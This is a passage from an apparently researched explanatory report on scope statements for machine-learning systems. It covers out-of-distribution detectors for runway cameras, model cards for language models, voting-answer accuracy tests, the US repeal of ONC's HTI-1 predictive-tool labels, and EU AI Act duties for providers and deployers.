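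This method can find relationships between parameters that experts would miss, such as which wind speeds occur with which levels of visibility. It only partly addresses Ryan and McDermid's concern, because people still choose which quantities to record. If nobody recorded air temperature, a hot-day take-off would still look familiar.

### How OOD detectors work

An OOD detector can work directly from the camera image, so it doesn't depend on the written list. Most detectors score how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

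The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, then calculates the class's probability by dividing its e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. If "runway", "taxiway" and "road" score 4, 1 and 0, the probability for "runway" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. The detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is too low. This can fail because the probabilities only compare the known classes with each other, so a canal that produces the same three scores also gets a 94% probability for "runway".

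Another kind of detector measures distance in feature space. The network reduces each image to an embedding before its final step, as the pathology models do.

1. The developer runs the training images through the network and stores their embeddings.
2. For each class, it calculates the average embedding μ. It also calculates the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the embeddings vary around their class averages in each direction.
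3. For a new image with embedding v, it computes the squared distance (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) to each class and keeps the smallest. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training images also vary a lot.
4. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds the threshold.

A developer usually sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate on familiar images that the network didn't train on. The share of unfamiliar images that the detector then misses depends on how much their scores overlap with those of the familiar images.

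The overlap is largest for inputs close to the training data. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, tested detectors on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One of the strongest methods had an AUROC of about 0.96 on images that looked very different from the classes, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 0.78 on other objects that resembled them. If the scores for images inside and outside the training classes follow bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs imply the following miss rates.

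| False alarms on familiar images | Missed, very different images (AUROC 0.96) | Missed, similar images (AUROC 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 89% |
| 5% | 20% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% |

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 approaches involve an unfamiliar runway scene that resembles the training images. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector would catch about three of the ten and raise about 50 false alarms on the other 990 approaches, so pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Newer detectors may do better than those of 2023, but a developer would have to show this on unfamiliar runways, because detecting pictures of textures is of little use to a pilot.

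The network can also classify an unfamiliar image correctly. The embeddings of some pathology models change a great deal from one hospital to another, so a distance detector could reject slides that the model would have got right. Errors can still occur on images that look familiar.

Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work because each would need its own training, assurance and ODD. A light sensor or an altimeter can only check a listed condition, but engineers already know how to certify these instruments.

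### EASA's rules and the industry standard in December 2026

Most of the European framework is still in draft. The 2024 concept paper is guidance, and it covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

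Binding requirements would come through a separate process. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to the regulations of each area of aviation. In September the agency was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements", according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

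The joint industry standard has also been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to prepare a standard intended to cover the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

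The standard isn't out yet, so no product can have approval under it, but EASA can still assess individual applications using its concept paper as guidance. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers as something the industry is exploring. The paper lists the agency's publications and research but no approved products, though it isn't a register of approvals and some products may have been approved. In it, EASA advises authorities to ask applicants early on what the limits of the system's intended domain are, what people should not use it for, and how the operator will notice if the data change after deployment.

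## Language models whose intended use is almost anything

A runway camera's ODD can give ranges for brightness and blur. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. It calls the model "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises" and gives as examples coding, tasks that the model carries out step by step on its own, and business processes that last for weeks. These uses seem to include almost any office job.

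Model cards are the usual scope statements for such systems, but the researchers who proposed them had much narrower models in mind.

### The card as first proposed

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, suggested that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every trained model. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
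- intended use, including out-of-scope uses
- factors that may affect accuracy, such as groups of people, instruments and surroundings
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- results, broken down by factor
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope field from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Another restricts a model to black-and-white images and refers readers to a different model for colour. Software can check both conditions before the model runs, and could stop if an input fails either one.

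"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The card for a smile detector rules out using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling. Epic's customers needed this kind of warning about what their model was trained to predict. The smile detector's card lists skin type, camera and lighting among the factors likely to matter, but breaks down the results only by age and gender, because the dataset had labels only for those two. Readers can therefore see which of the listed factors were not tested.

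The other sample card describes a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card is reliable only for the version it covers.

The format suits models with one kind of input and one kind of output. A general-purpose model might summarise a contract in Welsh or plan a chemistry lesson. Ten tasks, twenty languages and five document lengths already make 1,000 combinations, and for many of them people disagree about what a good answer is. A developer can't test them all, and a list of the untested ones would be too long to read.

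### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as of October 2022. Of about 75,000 models, 32,111 had a card. 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Only 8% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or out-of-scope use.

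In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents by hand and found that 32% said when not to use the model. That share is probably higher than for model documentation in general, because they deliberately chose mostly models whose documentation used the "model card" label, including many from large companies. One of the best cards, for an Nvidia model that detects people and bags, warned of poor results in dark scenes and on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, both of which an installer can check for. Such detail was rare. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) found that many projects had identical passages on ethics and most documents only briefly outlined the risks.

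Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Of the 500 models, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% stated a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

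The improvement since 2022 is smaller than these figures suggest, because Liang and colleagues counted obscure models too. The 75.2% also measures only whether safety information is present. Chae and colleagues complain that developers often write that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested it or when it failed. Among the 500 models, popularity explained almost none of the variation in how thorough the documentation was (R² below 0.01), while the developer's identity mattered much more. Legal duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly to the largest models, so documentation for many of the others depends on company habit.

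### Where a model works and what its users may do

A scope statement describes where a model works, and a test can show that the statement is wrong. An acceptable use policy sets out what the developer permits, which often differs from what the model does well. A model may write excellent phishing emails, for example, which most policies forbid. A user can also follow the policy perfectly and still rely on the model where it fails, such as by asking for a voting deadline and getting last year's date.

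A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its policy by closing accounts. A company that has released the weights can't see what people do with them, so it has to rely on the law. Chae and colleagues argue that the usual licences weaken its case. Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the 500 models, grants everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the work. It doesn't require users to accept anything, and it lists all the conditions for passing the work on. If the developer publishes a separate policy against a use such as surveillance, a user can reply that the licence already allows it.

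Alibaba's Qwen models, 96 of the 500, are an example of how this happens. Most carry the Apache licence. Alibaba has also published a usage policy, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a person who downloads a model may never learn the policy exists. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company links to without making sure users notice them. Meta avoids the conflict by including its policy in the Llama licence.

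Chae and colleagues recommend fuller safety information, standard policies and licences written for AI models. Licences with use restrictions would be easier to enforce, but a model with such a licence would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude fields of use. Better licences also wouldn't help a careful user find out whether the model can do the job.

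### Prompting developers to write more

To test whether software could improve model cards, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. It displays the recommended sections beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before export. Sixteen people who had shared models before took part in a laboratory experiment, eight with the tool and eight without. After learning about model cards, each had about 40 minutes to complete a poor card and update it for a new model.

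Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. If DocML made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, so each group of eight had 24 chances to correct one. The group with DocML made 9 corrections and the group without it made 10. DocML may have led people to cover more topics, but it didn't help them notice errors in the card. The researchers caution that a short laboratory session can't show what such prompts would do over months of real work.

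Writing a card takes little time if the evidence already exists, but it doesn't produce new evidence about where a model fails. For the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. A language model can also do some of this work. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), one wrote cards from the papers and files for 48 models, and 54% of the cards were entirely correct. Its sections on caveats and recommendations were less similar to the human versions than its factual sections were.

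Interviews suggest that missing evidence is the larger problem. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how 17 developers of generative models document their work. One had found it easy to define the use of an earlier model he built to detect empathy in text. He said of a language model, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose." He could only guess at possible misuse, so he asked his company's lawyers. The developer of a story-writing model left standard scores off his model card because they measured skills such as mathematics, and he knew of no good benchmark for stories.

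Other interviewees had reasons to write less. One asked why anyone would want to publicise weaknesses, and another had documented ethical issues at length but never received a comment on them. A developer at a start-up used the model card to tell users to check the model again on their own task. This is sensible because he couldn't know what the task would be, but it leaves the testing to users, who may not do it either. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these views are.

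### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define here

For the tumour detectors, out-of-distribution data came from a hospital that had supplied no training slides. For a language model, the equivalent would be a kind of text missing from its training data, but outsiders rarely know what those data contain. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data among the details Anthropic didn't disclose about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

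Full disclosure of the training data would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a model was trained on millions of English contracts and thousands of Welsh newspaper articles, but no Welsh contracts. Whether that gap matters depends on whether the model can combine what it learned from the two. CLIP did something similar when it recognized sketches of objects that its training data had not shown as sketches.

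The opposite problem is contamination, where the test questions or their answers are in the training data. If a share c of the questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is a, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If 30% of the test questions leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 60% will score 72%. A tester who doesn't know what fraction of the questions leaked can't recover the true accuracy from the score. Searching the training data for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases.

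### Four substitutes for a held-out source

Testers therefore look for questions that the model is unlikely to have seen, or that resemble its actual work. They can also write new ones. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 150 ordinary questions about voting in ten US states, with advice from current and former election officials. They put the questions to six models in June. Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Most of the rest were incomplete, but 12% of all answers were outdated or false, which could cause someone to lose their vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

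People have been asking online for decades how to register to vote, so a question about it isn't on a new subject just because the wording is new. Some of the errors suggest concept shift instead, because the correct answer changes when a state changes its law or sets new dates. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers, even though the testers had turned on web search.

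A tester can also use questions that appeared after the model's training data ended. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, reports 87.6% on programming problems dated January to May of that year. The model also scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, but 60.7% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both sets of problems were recent, so the gap probably reflects how much harder the Olympiad is. A tester therefore can't tell from the date alone whether a low score is due to difficulty or unfamiliarity. The questions also become less useful over time, because the training data of a model built a year later may include them and their solutions. A tester needs to know when training ended, and has to turn off web search or accept that the model may look up the answer.

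A tester can control for difficulty better by changing the names, numbers or language of a known question and comparing results on the two versions. De la Fuente and colleagues asked all their questions again in Spanish, and the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. Voting rules don't depend on the language of the question, so this is a covariate shift by construction. With 900 answers in each language, chance can't explain a gap of 16 points. But chance could explain much of the seven-point fall for GPT-5.5, which was measured on 150 answers in each language, each generated only once.

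Tests on samples of real prompts come closest to deployment conditions. For its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic and reported that the model's reasoning version made factual errors at a rate 65% lower than its predecessor, o3. Only OpenAI has those conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Real prompts also come without an answer key, so OpenAI used another language model with web access to find the errors. Sampling in proportion to use also provides little evidence about rare uses. If one conversation in 1,000 is about voting, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them.

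### Which system a voting test describes

De la Fuente and colleagues put their voting questions to five of the six models through an API, which lets software send text directly to a model. Companies' chat apps may add standing instructions, filters and special handling of election questions, so the researchers warn that their results may differ from what a voter would see in an app.

Meta offered no comparable API, so the questions for Muse Spark were typed into Meta's chatbot by hand. Muse Spark's last place therefore comes from comparing a chatbot with models tested through APIs.

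If a model did badly when tested through an API, its developer could object that the test left out the app's safeguards. The testers could check this by asking the same questions in the app. Suppose they asked 150 questions on each interface and about a third of the answers were wrong on both. Missing safeguards then couldn't explain most of the errors. But the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit from the safeguards.

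Even if the safeguards made a large difference, the API result would still matter to some users, such as a county that builds a voter helpline on the API and so gets the model without whatever the chat app adds. A voter who uses the app needs a test of the app. If the two tests gave very different results, the county would also know to add its own election safeguards, which would be useful to include in a scope statement.

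The app isn't one fixed system either. States United's *AI and Elections* tested consumer products in early 2026 in three ways: with a free ChatGPT account, with Google's AI in a private browser window, and with Google's AI through an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. It also reports a change in the output of Google's AI that seemed more pronounced for election questions than for others.

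Differences like these make headline error rates hard to compare. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That is about three times the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found a month later. The tests used different questions, models and definitions of an error, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots improved in between. To be useful, a result has to be reported with the product, version, interface, date and language, and whether web search was on.

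### Limitations three cards away

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Google's newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had no model card. Google DeepMind later promised, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), more information about training data and intended uses than earlier cards had given.

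In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. For known limitations, its card refers readers to the May 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That card lists benchmark scores and has a section on ethics and content safety, but for known limitations and acceptable usage it refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, which refers them to the November card for Gemini 3 Pro. A robot builder therefore has to follow three links to reach a card for a general-purpose model that came out eight months earlier. Shared limitations, such as a tendency to invent facts, may well carry over, but a limitation specific to robotics, such as trouble judging distances in a cluttered warehouse, belongs on the robot model's own card.

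Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) sets a more definite boundary. It covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Software enforces this boundary during use, which isn't possible for most scope statements. But the boundary concerns dangerous tasks, many of which the model may do well, so a deployer can't use it to identify where the model's answers are unreliable.

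Deployers have to find out for themselves whether a general-purpose model works for their use. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave accurate and complete answers to 84% of the English voting questions, but its score was more than 20 points lower in Spanish. A county that wanted to use it could restrict its helpline to English and to the questions it had tested, retest it whenever the model or the election rules changed, and send everyone else to the election office.

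## Laws that require a written scope, and one being repealed

Most developers who publish model cards do so by choice. US federal certification rules have required a similar document for predictive tools in hospital software since January 2025, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union has adopted broader rules that also restrict what users may do with a system, but has postponed them until at least December 2027.

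The US requirement comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use certified software, which they rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024 ONC published a regulation, HTI-1, which covered "predictive decision support interventions". ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024) defines these as decision-support technology whose models "derive relationships from training or example data". This definition includes logistic regression as well as neural networks, so both versions of Epic's sepsis model qualify.

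A software company that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product has to provide the label, even if another firm built the tool, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. This duty doesn't apply to tools that a hospital builds for itself.

### The 31 source attributes

The label consists of 31 "source attributes", which the regulation divides into nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | Content |
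|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, settings or patients to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | How the developer chose the training data, and how relevant those data are to the setting of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to limit bias |
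| External validation | 4 | Where, how and on which patients someone tested the tool on outside data, and who did it |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and from elsewhere, and any studies of outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer monitors the tool, and its results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

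The groups on purpose and out-of-scope use form an ordinary scope statement. The attribute on the relevance of the training data goes further, because the developer has to compare the training distribution with the one in deployment. The external validation group and the figures for outside data give evidence for that comparison, and the last two groups cover drift after the sale.

HTI-1 required companies to disclose external tests but not to run any. If nobody had tested a tool elsewhere, the software could show that the information was unavailable. That is still useful to a buyer, who might otherwise assume the tool had been tested elsewhere.

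A label like this would have given hospitals part of what they needed to know about Epic's sepsis model. They would have seen either results from outside hospitals or an admission that there were none. But none of its attributes covers accuracy before clinicians have ordered any treatment, the figure that showed the model depended on their suspicions.

### ONC's reasons for the repeal

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the labels as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulation that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The final version, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still drops the labels.

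California Department of Justice (2026) lists the four reasons in the proposal, in a letter from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that objects to all of them:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the labels.
- The savings and benefits that ONC had predicted in 2024 hadn't appeared.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme sell similar tools without labels, so oversight is inconsistent.
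- Removing the requirement will encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

ONC also argued in the final rule that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

The burden is real, because a company has to build a screen for every tool and keep its contents up to date, but ONC's published savings don't show how much the labels alone cost. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports a saving of $108.1 million a year for the whole rule. That is worth about $1.5 billion today if it continues forever and is discounted at 7% (108.1 million ÷ 0.07). Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets information blocking, certification cuts in new rule* reported an estimate of $1.53 billion for the proposal, which would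 have removed more than twice as many criteria. Either the 20 criteria ONC kept cost very little, or ONC calculated the two totals differently.

Bonta responds to the complaint about inconsistent oversight by arguing that certification matters because so many hospitals rely on it, and that matching the least regulated competitor would lower the standard for the software most hospitals use. He also argues that labels help innovation because hospitals will adopt tools more readily if they can see test results.

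### Whether anyone read the labels

In its proposal, ONC stated that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. The labels had been required for less than a year by then, which is little time for research to appear, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to believe that nobody read them. But supporters of the labels haven't shown that people read them.

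Bonta's letter draws on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office opened in August 2022. Many hospitals told his office that vendors treated important details as proprietary, and that they depended on vendors' own assurances that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Later in 2025 the coalition introduced its model cards in 36 health systems.

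This is good evidence that hospitals want the information, although members of a group that promotes responsible AI were always likely to favour transparency. It isn't evidence that hospitals used the federal labels, which didn't exist when the inquiry began. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide to hospital AI governance, comes closer to describing use. It makes the attributes a required item when a hospital considers a new tool, and reports that the rule led several large academic centres to adopt the format, but it doesn't establish how often the labels changed a decision.

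The argument also depends on who is meant to read the labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some identified the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams as the real audience. Suppose a committee reads a sepsis tool's label once before the hospital buys the tool and runs it on 40,000 stays. A log would show only one reading, although that reading affected every patient. ONC is probably right that few clinicians consult a label at the bedside, but that is weak evidence about its value to a committee.

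Bonta accepts that some providers may struggle to evaluate a product from its label, and thinks ONC should have revised the labels instead. A one-page version for purchasing teams, with the outside test results at the top, would have answered part of ONC's objection and cost developers less than a screen for clinicians.

### What is in force in December 2026

The label requirement is still law on 5 December 2026. The final rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date the label requirement ends. Until then, certified developers must supply the 31 attributes, keep them current and manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had relaxed some other deadlines, but for this criterion its *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025)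 only postpones a set of software updates from January to March 2026.

All three duties then end, but the criterion survives in a reduced form. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the proposal kept the basic requirement that software support decisions with evidence-based guidance, such as alerts that follow a published guideline.

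Two other sets of federal rules still apply to some predictive tools. The FDA regulates those that count as medical devices, though many tools built into hospital record systems fall outside its review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care, requires hospitals and doctors to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The labels listed those inputs, and Bonta objects that providers will still have this duty without the labels that helped them meet it.

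Hospitals can still ask for the same information in a contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends making disclosure of the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have little choice of supplier.

ONC accepted a similar argument elsewhere in the same rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Small and rural providers had warned that they lacked the bargaining power to get those features into contracts (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*). Gayed defends treating security and AI explanations differently, arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas the market can decide how a vendor explains its AI. But the hospitals in California's inquiry couldn't easily verify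 AI tools either, because they couldn't see how vendors had built them.

A label also can't replace records of how a tool performs in use. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software hadn't (22 of every 38). The software may have been set to pass doubtful requests to a person, so it hadn't necessarily made errors in these cases. But the example shows why a hospital should record how often its staff overrule a tool, especially once federal rules no longer require the developer to monitor it.

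### From intended purpose to the user's duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

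Suppose a Dutch company sells a program that ranks applications for warehouse jobs. The company trained it on Dutch applications, and its instructions limit it to warehouse jobs in the Netherlands. A retailer already using it there wants to use it in Portugal on machine-translated applications. Portuguese applicants list different schools, employers and qualifications, which is covariate shift. If a certificate that matters to Dutch employers is irrelevant in Portugal, the same application should also be ranked differently there, which is concept shift.

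| Article | Duty or definition | Effect on the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies | Warehouse jobs in the Netherlands |
| 10 | The provider's data must suit the people and the geographical setting of the intended use | Dutch applications may be enough for the Netherlands, but not for a version sold for Portugal |
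| 13 | The provider's instructions must give the accuracy, known limits and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | The company reports accuracy on Dutch applications and warns about translated ones |
| 15 | The provider must achieve suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | The program must cope with spelling mistakes and missing fields |
| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | The retailer breaks this duty by using the program in Portugal |
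| 25 | Some changes make the deployer the provider | The retailer may take on the company's duties |

Article 3 defines a program's intended purpose by its sales material and technical documents as well as its instructions. A company therefore can't safely advertise a program as "ready for all of Europe" while limiting it to the Netherlands in the manual.

Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Under Article 9, the provider must assess and manage the risks of such misuse. If the company knows many of its customers have warehouses in several countries, it should expect someone to try the program in Portugal. It could require customers to enter the country of each vacancy and have the program block any outside the Netherlands.

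The other duties mostly depend on the intended purpose. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, because a level suitable for ranking job applications would not be suitable for a surgical robot. A narrower purpose means fewer conditions to test, as a narrower operational design domain (ODD) does for an aircraft component. The company doesn't have to prove that its program works in Portugal if it doesn't offer it for use there.

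### When the user becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The company then has to meet all the requirements for providers, including the risk assessment, the technical documentation and a formal conformity check before use.

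The hiring program was already high-risk in the Netherlands, so moving it to Portugal doesn't fit the last situation. Whether the move is a substantial modification is less clear. The Act defines this as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Running the same program in another country arguably doesn't change the system. On that reading, the retailer breaks Article 26 but remains a deployer.

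If the retailer instead retrains the program on Portuguese applications, it does change the system, and it probably becomes the provider. Retraining on local data may be the best way to deal with the shift, as the experiment with one extra tumour slide suggested, but it brings far more legal work than using the unmodified program where it wasn't meant to be used. The retailer therefore has an incentive not to retrain. Fines weaken that incentive, since breaches of a deployer's or a provider's duties can both cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

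The rule on changes of purpose matters most for language models. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and the developer doesn't offer it for high-risk uses, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system without altering the model. The employer will rarely have the information about training data and testing that a provider needs. The original developer normally has to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its usage policy can be enough to do this, and the employer may then have to meet a provider's obligations without the developer's help.

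### The new dates and the unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Dutch company could therefore sell its program in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

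The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the supporting technical standards were late. The Act requires data that are "sufficiently representative" without defining how a company should measure this, and the standards are meant to supply methods. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed their original 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, and released a draft on quality management for public comment. A company that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, but only after the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

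### Disclosure and responsibility

A hospital could read a label that warned against using a tool on children and still use it on them without violating HTI-1. In a malpractice case, the label could still be evidence that the hospital knew of the limit. Under the AI Act, a deployer that ignores the instructions breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. This gives the instructions more legal force, but it also gives the company that writes them more to gain from the wording.

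Critics say makers can use written scopes to shift blame to users. A company could exclude so many conditions that almost every user would encounter one of them, then cite the manual after each failure. Tesla's position on Autopilot was somewhat similar, since the company held drivers responsible for limits that its software didn't enforce.

Defenders of written scopes can reply that the user often knows or controls things the maker can't. The Dutch company doesn't know where the retailer is hiring, and Google couldn't darken the examination rooms in Thai clinics. If makers were responsible for every use, they might stop selling to anyone whose conditions they couldn't inspect. The AI Act also makes it harder for providers to use a manual to avoid responsibility, because they have to consider foreseeable misuse and are held to the claims in their advertising.

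Those safeguards concern regulators and fines, while compensation for injured people depends on other laws. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective under the directive must consider its foreseeable use as well as its instructions, and warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

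Suppose a clinic uses an eye-screening program with an unapproved camera, the program misses a patient's disease, and the patient loses some sight. If a court finds the program defective because it should have rejected that camera's images, the maker owes the patient full compensation even though the clinic was also at fault. The maker can try to recover part of the money from the clinic. The directive wouldn't help a Portuguese applicant whom the hiring program wrongly ranked last, because it covers only death, injury and damage to property or data. That applicant would have to rely on employment, equality or data-protection law.

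The objection about blame is strongest when the user can't tell that a condition has been broken, or when the maker could easily have blocked the use. A retailer knows which country it is hiring in, so it is fair to hold it to a limit on country. But it can't reasonably be expected to notice that this year's Dutch applicants differ from those in the training data if the maker hasn't described that data. Labels and instructions can justify moving responsibility to the user only for conditions the user can check.
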